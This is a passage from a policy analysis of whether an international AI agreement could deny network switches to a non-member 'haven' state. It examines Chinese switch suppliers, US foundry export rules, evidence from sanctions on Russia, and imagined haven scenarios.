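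These systems use version 2.0 of the UnifiedBus link. Huawei published its specifications in September 2025 and invited other companies to build products with it. SuperClusters are larger still, and the Atlas 950 version joins up to 64 SuperPoDs. For SuperClusters, Huawei offers either RoCE or UBoE, which carries UnifiedBus over Ethernet. Xu recommends UBoE because it needs fewer switches and optical modules, and says customers can keep their existing Ethernet switches.

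Huawei also announced a CloudEngine Ethernet switch with 128 ports at 800 Gb/s, for a total of 102.4 Tb/s, the same as a Tomahawk 6. Connecting the 131,072 accelerators of the worked example at 200 Gb/s each would take 768 of these switches. On paper, this would be the best replacement a haven could buy.

But the number of ports on a box doesn't show how many chips are inside. Broadcom needed a 7-nanometre process to get 25.6 Tb/s on one chip and finer processes for its later chips, and Xu says Huawei has no access to advanced processes. A box with 128 ports might contain twelve chips of 25.6 Tb/s or six of 51.2 Tb/s. Such a box would cost more to build than a Tomahawk 6 switch, use more power and add some delay, but it would still work. A haven has little reason to care about the chip count if the price is tolerable.

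### Other Chinese switch makers

Several other Chinese companies sell switches for AI clusters, but many of their products contain American chips. These products would not give a haven an independent source of switches, because Broadcom could stop supplying chips to the companies that make them.

| Company | Switch chips | Relevant products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei | Its own | UB systems, CloudEngine Ethernet switches |
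| Centec | Its own | Ethernet chips of up to 25.6 Tb/s |
| ZTE | Some of its own | Ethernet switches, a chip for scale-up networks |
| Sugon | Its own | A network similar to InfiniBand, 400 Gb/s per port |
| H3C | Mostly bought, largely from Broadcom | Ethernet switches of up to 51.2 Tb/s |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent | Mostly bought, largely from Broadcom | Switches they design for their own data centres |

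Centec, in Suzhou, is the nearest Chinese equivalent of Broadcom, since it designs Ethernet chips and sells them to other switch makers. Its fastest series, Arctic, goes up to 25.6 Tb/s, the class that ByteDance and Meta used for the large training runs described earlier. A switch built on that chip could have 128 ports at 200 Gb/s, so a haven would need 5,120 of them to connect 131,072 accelerators in three tiers. Centec had delivered only small batches of these chips by 2024, when its revenue from all products was about $150 million. An order for 5,120 chips would be large for a company of that size.

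Sugon, a supercomputer maker, has the Chinese network most similar to InfiniBand. In late 2025 it presented a system of 10,240 accelerators connected by this network, called scaleFabric, which uses Chinese-designed network cards and switch chips. The cards matter as much as the switches because a haven could in principle install them in servers it already owns. It would also need software that works with Nvidia's accelerators, and no large training run is known to have used Sugon's cards with those accelerators.

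ZTE designs some of the forwarding chips in its larger switches and has shown a scale-up switch chip called Lingyun. H3C sells more switches than Centec or Sugon but depends more on Broadcom. The big cloud companies know how to design and run very large networks, as Alibaba's HPN and ByteDance's MegaScale show, but both networks use American chips.

### Who would fabricate the chips

Since 2020, US rules have barred TSMC and other foreign chip manufacturers from making Huawei's designs without a licence. Huawei has mostly turned to SMIC, the main Chinese manufacturer known to produce 7-nanometre-class chips. Xu expects Chinese manufacturing processes to lag for "a relatively long time". He presents the SuperPoDs, which connect many ordinary chips very well, as the way round this.

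Huawei also got chips from TSMC after the ban, through other companies' orders. According to a letter by the chairman of the US House Select Committee on China, exports of unpackaged dies to chip designers outside China let Huawei obtain millions of them. Those were mainly accelerator dies, but the same method would work for switch chips.

Chip output is the main limit on Huawei's AI business, but a haven's network would use very little of it. A haven with 131,072 accelerators would need 14,336 switches of 12.8 Tb/s each. If each switch chip is as large as 800 square millimetres, a wafer holds about 65, and if half of them work, the order needs about 450 wafers. By most estimates, SMIC's advanced lines process thousands of wafers a month. The accelerators, with two dies each, would need more than ten times as many wafers as the switches. Most switch chips also don't use high-bandwidth memory,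 which China has struggled to make and which limits its accelerator output.

Huawei's deliveries also support this conclusion. If the 300 SuperPoDs it had deployed by September 2025 were all full-sized, they contained about 134,000 UB switch chips, nine times the haven's order. Huawei could not simply ship those chips to a haven with Nvidia servers, because they carry UB traffic rather than ordinary Ethernet. But the deliveries suggest that a Chinese company can obtain switch chips of roughly this class by the hundred thousand.

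It is much less clear that China can make many chips of the Tomahawk 6 class. Without enough of them, a haven that wants to match the largest developers would need more tiers of switches, more cables and more power.

### How the US rule on chip foundries reaches switch chips

An American rule meant for AI chips has, perhaps by accident, become one of the tighter limits on Chinese switches. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) deals with foundries, companies such as TSMC that make chips to other firms' designs. A foundry often cannot tell how powerful a customer's chip will be, since the customer may hide the design or have several dies packaged together elsewhere. Foundries must therefore presume that any logic chip made on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or finer is a controlled AI chip for data centres, unless someone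 trustworthy shows otherwise.

A switch chip is a logic chip, and every recent high-end one uses such a process. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* also interprets the rule as covering all logic chips at these nodes, whether or not they are controlled items. The presumption depends on how the foundry makes the chip, so it applies to switch chips even though they do almost no AI arithmetic.

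The 2025 rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The designer has BIS's approval, or qualifies temporarily as "authorised" because it comes from Taiwan or certain countries that cooperate on export controls.
- The foundry packages the chip itself outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- A packaging company with BIS's approval attests to the same thing.

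For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the threshold rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

Broadcom, Marvell, Cisco and Nvidia are among the 33 approved designers, so the presumption does not hinder the main American switch makers. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot get approval, because BIS thinks they might face pressure to lie to the foundry. In April, BIS (2026) extended the application deadline for designers elsewhere to December 31, 2026.

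The transistor count used to matter a great deal to Chinese switch designers. The rule estimates it by multiplying the area of the die by the number of transistors the process can fit into each square millimetre. A 16-nanometre process fits roughly 30 million, and the largest die that standard equipment can print is about 860 square millimetres, so a chip with one such die stays below the threshold of 30 billion. At 7 nanometres the density is about three times as high, and a die of only 330 square millimetres reaches the threshold. High-end switch chips go far beyond it. Nvidia says that Spectrum-4, its 51.2 Tb/s chip, has 100 billion transistors.

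Until recently, a Chinese designer such as ZTE could probably have had TSMC make a 12.8 Tb/s chip at 16 nanometres without a US licence, but not one that competes with Spectrum-4.

The rule of November 2026 closed that gap. According to *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in South Korea's Electronic Times, attestations about transistor counts no longer help designers that are located in China, Russia or other countries of concern, or whose parent company is headquartered there. The same applies to designers in the five countries that the rule added to the chip controls, where BIS suspects that front companies could be set up with Chinese money. All these designers can now qualify only by being approved or authorised themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster likewise says that the change narrows the options according to the designer's location or parent.

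By narrowing the exceptions, BIS also showed that the rule was still in force and that foundries still had to check customers outside China. The committee chairman's letter complained that BIS had left this unclear when it announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a related rule on AI exports.

Foundries reacted within days. TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence, according to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), and Chinese designers will mostly have to use 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, relays reports that Samsung has also paused some shipments and that phone and car chips are among those affected. Foundries can no longer argue that a chip falls outside the controls because its designer meant it for something other than AI, which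 is the argument a designer of switch chips would have used.

Together, the export controls let Broadcom sell its newest switch chip to most Chinese buyers without a licence but require TSMC to get one before delivering a much slower chip that a Chinese company designed. This combination makes little sense as a way to keep China short of switches, but it suits members of an AI agreement who want to prevent new sources of switches from appearing. They would already have this part of the policy in place.

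A designer limited to 28 nanometres could still build a switch chip. Broadcom's first Tomahawk, from 2014, used that process and offered 32 ports at 100 Gb/s. Such switches are hardly practical for a cluster of 131,072 accelerators, but a cluster of a few thousand would be feasible. The foundry rule also does not directly bind SMIC. The Chinese designers that TSMC turns away will presumably compete with Huawei for SMIC's finer processes.

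### China's dependence on Broadcom

Chinese state enterprises seem mostly not to use Chinese switches, though one would expect them to if Chinese companies can make them. The Chinese body that oversees state-owned enterprises surveyed data centres under state control and found that Broadcom's switches could account for as much as 90% of the equipment in use, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Reuters' *China surveys Broadcom switch use in state data centers, FT reports* (2026). Reuters could not verify the report.

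The figure is an upper estimate, and it describes equipment that data centres bought over many years, much of it probably for work other than AI. It also reflects buyers' preferences more than Chinese firms' ability to supply switches. Most of these buyers could get Broadcom's fast, reliable and familiar products without a licence, so they had little reason to try Chinese ones. Still, Huawei and Centec together seem unlikely to be able to replace nine-tenths of the switches in China's state data centres within a year or two.

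Reuters names Broadcom, Nvidia and Huawei as the sellers of high-end switches in China. Nvidia's products are already barred from state-backed data centres, so Huawei is the main alternative to Broadcom in those facilities. The survey may lead to informal guidance for state data centres to cut their use of Broadcom, as part of a campaign to use Chinese chips in China.

This could first hinder a haven and later help it. For the next few years, state buyers would buy Chinese switches that might otherwise be exported. After that, China would have a larger and far more experienced switch industry, and exporting would be easier. The replacement would also take large numbers of working Broadcom switches out of service, and a haven could use them second-hand.

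### Which accelerators Chinese networks can connect

A haven that has already stockpiled Nvidia accelerators cannot connect them with UB switches, because UB links start at transceivers built into each Ascend die and Nvidia's chips don't have them. With an open specification, other chip designers could add UB ports to future accelerators, but this doesn't help with existing ones.

UBoE doesn't help either. It lets Huawei's accelerators communicate through ordinary Ethernet switches, including American ones, but doesn't let ordinary accelerators use Huawei's UB switches.

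Huawei's CloudEngine Ethernet switches, by contrast, forward standard packets, so they can serve any accelerator with a RoCE network card. Switches with chips from Centec or ZTE can do the same. These are the Chinese products that matter for the stockpile. They can replace the scale-out network but not NVLink, so the haven would still depend on the NVLink connections already inside its servers.

A haven without a stockpile could instead buy complete Huawei systems, whose accelerators come with their scale-up network built in. To join several of these systems, it would need RoCE switches, which Huawei also sells. The agreement's controls on switches and American accelerators would not prevent this. The haven's supply would depend on whether China was willing to sell AI hardware at all.

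### Whether Chinese firms would sell

Huawei has sold few AI systems abroad so far. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 Ascend accelerators, but the ministry soon withdrew the statement, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascends in Malaysia. Two months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered an older Ascend to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, in the low thousands at most, but had not made a deal. Huawei was therefore willing to sell abroad but had little to offer. It planned to begin selling Ascend systems in South Korea in 2026.

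A shortage at home explains much of this. A US official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most or all of them for China. American officials have some interest in giving a low figure, but this one is compatible with Huawei's own number of 300 SuperPoDs, which contain about 115,000 accelerators when full. The November 2026 rule may worsen the shortage, because Chinese developers that can no longer rent American chips abroad will look for Huawei's Ascend chips.

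Switches are far less scarce than accelerators, for the wafer-supply reasons given above. Huawei also has a long-established business abroad, which brought in nearly 30% of its revenue in 2024. Much of that came from telecommunications networks in countries that the United States had urged not to buy from Huawei. Selling a few hundred or a few thousand Ethernet switches to a foreign data centre would be routine for the company. Its weak exports of Ascend accelerators are therefore little evidence of whether it would sell switches to a haven that had stockpiled accelerators.

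US warnings may deter some buyers. In May 2025 BIS told companies that using an Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips with American technology and without the necessary licence. BIS first wrote that this applied to use anywhere in the world, then softened the wording after China objected. BIS named only accelerators, but the same reasoning might apply to a Huawei switch chip designed or made in a similar way.

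The threat works best on buyers with something to lose, such as a bank or telephone company that relies on American software and chips. A haven that members of an agreement already refuse to supply has much less to lose, and its state-owned AI developer might have nothing. The warning could even help Huawei, which would be the only large supplier still willing to sell to it.

### China inside or outside the agreement

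If China joined the agreement, the fifth premise would be fairly strong. Beijing would have to restrict exports by Huawei, a few other designers and SMIC, and it has shown that it can make exporters obey. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025, and foreign manufacturers ran short of supplies within weeks of the 2025 measure. Switches are harder to control than raw materials, because ordinary businesses abroad have good reasons to buy them. China would also have to decide what to do about the many Huawei Ethernet switches already running in other countries. Still, every large maker of high-radix switch chips would be under a member's jurisdiction.

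If China had accepted limits on its own AI developers, it would have as much reason as the United States to oppose a haven that ignored those limits. It would also gain little by breaking the agreement to supply one. The switches in the worked example would cost $270 million, about 0.2% of Huawei's annual revenue.

If China stayed outside the agreement, members could not keep a haven from building a cluster with older-class switches. Huawei can supply those now in the numbers a haven needs, and members could neither forbid the sale nor cut off SMIC's existing factories. They could only slow the supply of the newest class. China itself would be a larger problem than the haven, since it could use its own accelerators and networks, on its own territory, to do whatever the agreement forbids. Havens might then prefer to rent computing power in China, or China might prefer to keep its hardware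 at home.

China could stay outside the agreement but promise to follow the export rules, as it did with missiles. It never joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, which coordinates controls on missile exports, but in the early 1990s it promised the United States that it would observe the regime's guidelines. The United States still imposed sanctions in 1993 over Chinese transfers of missile equipment to Pakistan, and disputes over sales by Chinese companies continued for years. A promise about network switches would be harder to keep and much harder for others to check, because missiles are conspicuous and have few buyers, while any data centre might order switches.

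## Whether a refusal to sell switches could be enforced

Even if every government with a large switch maker joined the agreement, switches could reach a haven through other countries. The sixth premise is that members could prevent this. The closest evidence comes from Western governments' restrictions on exports of network equipment to Russia since 2022.

### How switches compare with accelerators

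A product is easier to control when buyers need many expensive units and few people have an ordinary use for it. Accelerators fit this description much better than Ethernet switches do.

| Feature | Accelerators | Ethernet switches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units in the 131,072-accelerator cluster | 131,072 | 768 of the newest, or 14,336 old ones |
| Approximate cost | $3.3 to $3.9 billion at H100 prices | $270 million for the newest |
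| Power draw | 92 megawatts for H100s | 1.5 to 3 megawatts for the newest |
| Legitimate buyers | Mostly AI developers, cloud companies and laboratories | The same, plus telephone companies, banks and ordinary data centres |
| Used market | Fairly new | Large and long established |
| Telling AI use from other use | Usually possible | Hard, because the same chips serve both |

The two orders are similar shares of world supply. The accelerators would cost 3% to 4% of what Nvidia's data-centre business earns in a quarter, and the 768 switches would take about 5% of a quarter's newest Ethernet ports. But a haven could use older switches, and members would have very few switches to look for. A cluster of 1,024 H100s, enough to break the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, needs only six of the newest switches.

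Investigators can also learn less from switch orders than from chip orders. BIS treats it as a warning sign if a buyer's site lacks the power, cooling or space for the AI chips it has ordered, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. That test is much less useful for switches, because many ordinary data centres could power all 768 switches.

In one American case, prosecutors accused a group of exporting, or trying to export, at least $160 million of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. At H100 prices, that is roughly 5,000 to 6,500 accelerators, and about 36 of the newest switches could connect 6,000 of them. Investigators broke up the group, but it had allegedly operated since 2023, and they announced the case only in December 2025.

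InfiniBand switches would be easier to control, because a large order from an unknown buyer would stand out. But a state outside the agreement can build an AI cluster without them.

### What happened to Russia's network equipment

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and others restricted exports of many technologies to Russia. They later agreed on a "common high-priority" list of the goods that mattered most for weapons. The list now covers 50 types of goods, including network switches and routers.

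The US and EU controls on Russia left gaps for civilian networks. *The Impact and Limits of Sanctions on Russia's Telecoms Industry* (Kolomychenko, 2024) reports that the United States exempted ordinary telecommunications a month after imposing its controls, while the EU's ban covered civilian networks only if the Russian state controlled them. Cisco, Nokia and Ericsson left the Russian market anyway.

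Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Sanctions*, used Russian customs records up to the end of 2023 to compare sanctioned trade with other trade. Russia's imports of sanctioned products from the countries that had banned their export fell by 62%. Friendlier countries such as China and Turkey replaced about half of the lost imports, mostly by re-exporting goods made elsewhere, and Russia's total imports of sanctioned products fell by 27%.

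Estimates for the high-priority goods vary widely:

| Study | Data | Fall in value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bilousova and colleagues | Russian customs records, first ten months of 2023 | 10% |
| Simola | Other countries' export figures, first half of 2023 | About 40% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | Other countries' export figures, up to 2025 | More than half, for an extended period |

The first estimate comes from *Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024), the second from *Latest developments in Russian imports of sanctioned technology products* (Simola, 2023), and the third from *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026). The larger estimates are probably too high, because countries that fear American sanctions have a reason to hide their sales. An earlier edition of the tracker (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026)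 acknowledges that its method undercounts the trade. But full customs records are available only up to 2023, so nobody can repeat the first calculation for later years.

Egorov and colleagues also found that sanctions did not reduce imports of the critical components used directly in weapons. Russia kept buying what it wanted most, and switches would presumably be among the goods a haven wanted most.

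Export controls on Russia have had mixed results for network equipment. Simola found that Russia had replaced less than half of its lost imports of base stations, which connect mobile phones to the network. But network devices and servers were China's top high-priority exports to Russia in the three months to July 2024, totaling $362 million, according to S&P Global (2024). Israel, which did not join the controls, supplied 18% of Russia's imports of one type of data-transmission equipment in early 2023.

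Risinger and Hilgenstock found little evidence that the sanctioning countries had rerouted exports on a large scale through Russia's customs-union partners, but network equipment may be an exception. The United States, Sweden and Latvia sold those partners noticeably more of it after 2022, although the Netherlands, previously Russia's main supplier, did not.

Members would get little warning of a haven's purchases from trade statistics. In 2021 Russia imported about 44.5 million devices worth $2.9 billion under the two customs codes that cover most telecommunications equipment. They averaged $65 each, so most must have been home routers and similar goods. A few dozen expensive switches would not be noticeable in the totals.

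The main reason to doubt that an embargo would hold is that the haven would need few switches. Using a commercial database, Kolomychenko counted $62.7 million of Cisco-branded equipment that entered Russia in 2022. At the $694 per port assumed earlier, that money would buy about 90,000 switch ports, enough to connect 30,000 accelerators in a two-tier network. Most of the Cisco equipment was surely of other kinds. But imports on that scale could be enough for one AI cluster, even if they were too small to meet the needs of Russia's telephone companies.

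Two differences from Russia's case would help members of an agreement. China now supplies 75% to 85% of Russia's high-priority imports, and this source would mostly disappear if China joined the agreement. Russia is also a large economy with friendly neighbours, while few countries might be willing to take risks for a small haven.

### Higher prices and delays

Sanctions did make many goods more expensive. Korhonen and Simola (2025), in *From sanctions to price surges*, found large price increases even when the seller's country had imposed no sanctions. According to The Moscow Times (2025), China's prices for export-controlled goods rose by 87% for Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for other buyers. Higher prices can raise the value of trade even as the quantity falls. Fortune (2025) reports that the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76% over the same period,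 while the quantity fell by 13%.

By 2025, Russia was paying China about four times as much for high-priority goods as China's other customers paid, according to Risinger and Hilgenstock. The markup was smallest for chips and for the group that includes network equipment. Russia even paid non-Chinese suppliers less than the world price for goods in the network equipment group, perhaps because it was buying simpler or older products. Emlinger and Lefebvre (2025) also found in *Working Around Sanctions* that Russia's new suppliers tended to be cheaper than its old ones, although its overall import prices rose 15.7% in the second quarter of 2022.

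A haven that paid four times the normal price for its 768 switches would spend about $800 million more. This extra cost would be noticeable but hardly prohibitive, at a fifth to a quarter of the cost of its accelerators.

Delay is harder to estimate because none of these studies measured how long buyers waited for a switch. Russia's high-priority imports fell to well under half their previous level immediately after the invasion, and Chinese supplies had begun to recover by late 2022. Telecom operators cut investment by 23.7% that year and installed over 60% fewer new base stations, but they had also lost access to Western finance. So a delay of several months seems plausible for a haven that started with no switches, though buying early could avoid much of it.

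### Equipment the haven already has

A haven could stockpile switches while other states negotiated the agreement, and Russian companies seem to have done something similar with chips. Russia's imports of the highest-priority chips from the Netherlands rose from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, two months before the invasion of Ukraine. After the invasion, Russia's telecom operators hurried to buy what equipment they still could. Kolomychenko estimated that these reserves would last until the end of 2024 at most.

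A haven would also have switches in its existing data centres, and a government that cared enough about AI could move them to AI clusters. The country's banks and public services would suffer, which might deter a democracy more than a dictatorship. A small state with few large data centres might not have enough fast switches to move.

Suppliers can at least avoid leaving stock behind. In 2022 Russia banned exports of telecom equipment already in the country, so that departing foreign companies would have to sell it there. Cisco instead destroyed stock worth about €26 million. Members could ask switch makers to keep little inventory in any state that looked likely to become a haven.

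### Ending updates, support and spare parts

Members could also forbid suppliers from maintaining the switches a haven already has. This would have little effect at first, since switches keep working without updates and an unpatched security flaw matters less in a cluster isolated from the internet. But the haven's engineers would have to fix bugs without the maker's help, which could take them weeks if a fault appeared only at large scale.

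A haven could replace failed switches for years from a small reserve. If one switch in fifty failed each year, a cluster with 768 of them would lose about 15 annually, and a reserve of 10% would last five years. Transceivers would run out sooner. At the failure rate that Liao and colleagues cite, a two-tier cluster of 131,072 accelerators would have about 52,000 link failures a year. Technicians can fix many of these by cleaning or reseating a connector, but the haven would still need a large supply of replacements. Members who wanted to degrade a network over time should therefore restrict transceivers as well as switches. They would need China's help, because Chinese companies are among the largest transceiver makers.

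Russia's experience also suggests that networks decay slowly. In March 2024, Kolomychenko predicted that the country's telecom networks could work normally for at least another decade, although manufacturers had mostly stopped repairing them. Much of the equipment that operators could get went to repairs, so expansion suffered first.

Russian data centres show some signs of wear. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, in *Data Centers in russia Are Failing En Masse* (2026), reports that failures have affected about 20% of commercial data centres. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making such a claim, but the details fit a slow decline. The report describes equipment that is 10 to 15 years old, and the parts it lists are batteries, generators and cooling systems rather than switches.

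Replacement parts are also less reliable. www1.ru's *Russian IT Market Hit by Wave of "Fake Hardware"* (2026) reports an estimate by the Russian company K2Tech that 18.2% of parts for servers and storage systems were counterfeit by the end of 2025, with Cisco among the most copied brands. Replacing whole systems is difficult because Western brands made up as much as 80% of Russia's data-centre hardware in early 2022 and new equipment has to be compatible with the old, according to The Insider. Bad parts could do more harm in a training cluster than in an office, because one slow component can slow the whole training run.

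Even so, a network lasts many years, much longer than the months needed for a training run. The haven's accelerators would probably wear out before its network, since GPUs failed far more often than switches and cables in Meta's Llama 3 run. Ending support would mostly limit the haven's ability to expand.

### Pressure on countries that let switches through

Members could threaten countries that allowed switches to pass through to a haven. In its November 2026 rule on AI chips, BIS promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion and lists what it may do to them:

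- restrict imports from the country
- require new licences for its purchases of advanced chips
- lower its standing in the US export control system
- put the foreign companies or people involved on the Entity List, or temporarily ban exports to them.

The United States would have to extend these threats to switches. BIS says only that it "will consider" such steps, and the rule is too new to know whether BIS would take them.

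Trade with India suggests that such threats can work quickly. Russia's imports from India of one group of high-priority goods, which includes computer servers, rose from at most about $10 million a month in 2023 to $137 million in August 2024, then fell to $7 million in September. In July, a senior US Treasury official had reportedly warned Indian banks about handling such trade, and Risinger and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the threat of American sanctions on the banks. Huawei also stopped signing new contracts in Russia for equipment with American technology, according to Kolomychenko, though resellers continued to bring its products in.

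But the trade with India had grown for months before it stopped. At its peak, two months of trade was worth as much as all 768 of the haven's switches. A threat that ends a continuing trade may come too late to prevent a one-time purchase, so members would have to make the threat in advance and find the first shipments quickly.

Enforcing a refusal to sell switches would require more staff. Congress raised BIS's budget for fiscal 2026 by 23%, including several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster, but the budget started from a low base. In 2024, Bilousova and colleagues judged that the agencies enforcing the controls on Russia, including the American ones, were not adequately equipped, and that the EU had no unified enforcement. BIS must also now license AI chips for five more countries. Checking buyers of switches would add a market with far more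 kinds of customer, in which data-centre Ethernet alone is worth $10 billion a quarter.

### Where to draw the line

Members would have to decide which switches to control. They could limit the total bandwidth of a switch chip, the number of ports, or the number of switches each buyer may have.

| Line | What it would miss | Whom it would wrongly catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips of 51.2 Tb/s or more | The 25.6 Tb/s class that ByteDance and Meta used for large runs | Cloud companies updating ordinary data centres |
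| Chips of 12.8 Tb/s or more | Older switches with 32 ports at 100 Gb/s | Most cloud companies and many large telecom operators |
| More than 64 ports | 64-port switches in additional tiers | Offices with many slow ports, unless the rule also sets a minimum speed |
| More than six of the newest switches per buyer | Purchases split among several buyers, and switches bought earlier | Almost any large data centre |

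Total bandwidth is the clearest of these because it is a fixed property of the chip. Port count is a poor measure, since the same 51.2 Tb/s chip can have 64 fast ports or 512 slower ones. Makers would still have an incentive to sell chips just below any bandwidth limit, as Nvidia did with the A800. The limit would also need to be very low to prevent small clusters, since about 160 of the 32-port switches from the mid-2010s can connect 1,024 accelerators at 100 Gb/s each.

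The number of switches matters most for the size of a cluster, but a limit per buyer is hard to enforce because an order can be split among several buyers. Tang and Tran (2026) discuss the same difficulty with rented computing power in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*. Some of the experts they consulted thought that if users could split a job across ten clusters, regulators might need a threshold ten times lower, which would subject more lawful users to monitoring. If the limit on switches were also made ten times lower, a cap of 1,024 accelerators would correspond to less than one of the newest switches per buyer, and a cap of 12,800 to seven or eight, which is still a routine purchase for a data centre.

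Members could instead require a licence for every fast switch going to the haven and, for other destinations, ask sellers only to report large or unusual orders. The strict rule for the haven would still affect its ordinary networks. In Russia, the state operator Rostelecom installed 1,000 base stations in remote areas in 2023 instead of the planned 2,000, and Kolomychenko argues that such hardships helped the government's propaganda. Exempting slower switches would spare most telephone and office networks, but would also let the haven build small clusters.

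For sales elsewhere, Bilousova and colleagues recommend starting with the first sale to a distributor, because goods become harder to trace after that. The few designers of switch chips and the largest switch makers could probably spot an unexplained order for 768 of the newest switches, but they would have little reason to notice an order for six.

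## What withholding switches adds to withholding AI chips

The states that could keep switches from a haven could also keep accelerators from it, and without accelerators the haven would have nothing to connect. Members therefore gain nothing by withholding switches if they can stop the accelerators. If smugglers defeat the controls on accelerators, they will probably get switches through too, because anyone who can bring 100,000 accelerators into a country can bring in a thousand switches by the same route.

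Refusing to sell switches therefore matters mainly when the haven gets its accelerators legally. It might have bought them before the agreement began, or might buy them from a country outside it. Members might also sell it accelerators for limited purposes.

### Three imagined havens

The havens in this table are thought experiments. Each has 100,000 accelerators, about as many as xAI's Colossus had in 2024.

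- The Nvidia haven bought GB200 NVL72 racks just before the agreement began, but it has no switches to join them.
- The Huawei haven buys complete systems from Huawei after the agreement begins.
- The mixed haven has 50,000 H100s, 50,000 accelerators of other kinds, and 5,000 old Ethernet switches of the 12.8 Tb/s class.

| Imagined haven | Effect of refusing switches | Assumption that decides it |
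| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | A delay, or a hard cap of one rack per run if no switches of any age get through | Whether it can find about 1,200 of the newest switches or 22,000 old ones |
| Huawei | Nothing | Whether China allows Huawei to sell |
| Mixed | A cost penalty | How many switches it already owns |

The Nvidia haven has 1,389 racks, and NVLink already joins the 72 accelerators inside each. NVIDIA's *Networking Physical Topologies* describes a design for the newer GB300 racks in which a separate network of Spectrum Ethernet switches connects the racks. A haven could therefore own the racks but lack that network. But most buyers would order both together, so members would have to act in the short time between the two deliveries.

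If the haven found no switches at all, every training run would have to fit in one rack, but those runs could still be large. A rack running at half its peak speed on 16-bit numbers would take a little over four months to reach 10^24 operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. It has enough memory to train a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, although pretraining that model would take about fourteen months. The haven could carry out 1,389 single-rack runs at once.

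The cap would be much tighter if the haven had bought eight-GPU H100 servers instead of racks. One such server would need about eight years to reach 10^24 operations. So withholding scale-out switches achieves less as scale-up networks grow. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), electrical links limit a scale-up network to about one rack, or 72 to 144 GPUs, but optical links could extend it beyond 1,152. At the GB200's speed, 1,152 accelerators would reach the draft's limit in eight days.

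The missing network would matter a great deal for the largest runs. With a network connecting all its racks, the haven could perform 10^24 operations in just over two hours and about 2 × 10^27 in six months, four times as many as Grok 4's training took.

To give each accelerator 400 Gb/s, the haven would need about 1,200 of the newest switches, arranged as two separate networks of 200 Gb/s each, or about 22,000 old 64-port switches. Either way, its cluster would have only as much bandwidth relative to computing speed as the one the Abu Dhabi institute used for Falcon-180B, which was about 1/25 the size. If the haven can get the newest switches through a reseller, the refusal delays it by perhaps several months. If it can get only old ones, it also pays more.

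The haven could also train over much slower links. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training in which small groups of accelerators work separately and exchange compressed updates over ordinary internet connections. A run equivalent to 10^25 operations costs about three times as much over links of 100 megabits per second as it would in a single cluster. The penalty grows for larger runs, mainly because averaging the work of many separate copies of a model wastes more of that work. Larger groups of accelerators, such as whole racks, reduce the waste.

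Rahman most recently checked the simulator against Covenant-72B, a real 72-billion-parameter model that spent 94.5% of its training time computing. The model is far larger than the volunteer-trained one mentioned earlier but still small by current standards. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) says it is unclear how far such methods can keep up with the largest developers. For the Nvidia haven, these methods would replace the hard cap with a higher cost for runs of moderate size, and perhaps for larger ones.

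**The Huawei haven** would need 261 CloudMatrix 384 systems, which contain about 117,000 of Huawei's own switch chips. It could also buy the Ethernet switches that connect the systems from Huawei. Tang and Tran report that analysts generally rate Nvidia's H200 above Huawei's Ascend chips in cluster-scale networking, so the haven's network might be worse than one built with Nvidia's systems. But withholding American switches would not add to that drawback, which comes from choosing Huawei.

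If China joined the agreement and stopped the sale, the haven would have no accelerators, so a separate rule on switches would again make no difference. China could in theory allow the sale of CloudMatrix systems and forbid the sale of Ethernet switches, but a single system could still exceed the draft's limit.

**The mixed haven** could join its 50,000 H100s in three tiers with about 3,900 of its 5,000 old switches. Each accelerator would have 200 Gb/s, which, relative to computing speed, is within the range developers have already used. At a third of its peak speed, the cluster would reach the draft's limit in under a day. In three months it could perform about 1.3 × 10^26 operations, a quarter of Grok 4's total. It could run slower on such old switches, but even at a tenth of the assumed speed, it would pass the limit within a week.

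The refusal would mainly stop this haven from improving its network. The remaining 1,100 switches could connect about 14,000 of the other accelerators, and the rest would have to work in small groups. Mixing these accelerators into the H100 cluster would be unwise, because a slow link can delay the whole training run. The haven could instead link separate clusters loosely. Rahman cites experiments in which different kinds of chip shared a training run this way without making the model worse. The haven could also use unconnected accelerators for work such as inference and generating answers for reinforcement learning.

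### Selling accelerators that work only in small groups

Members might prefer to sell a haven AI chips that can run models but can't join a large cluster. In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, proposed a way to do this called the "fixed set". As *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes it, the maker assembles chips into a pod, with full-speed links between them but only very slow links to anything outside. A security component built into the hardware checks for changes, and the chips stop working if someone has altered their firmware or added another chip.

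The buyer could still use the pod for inference, but training a large model across many pods would be very slow if the limit on outside traffic were low enough.

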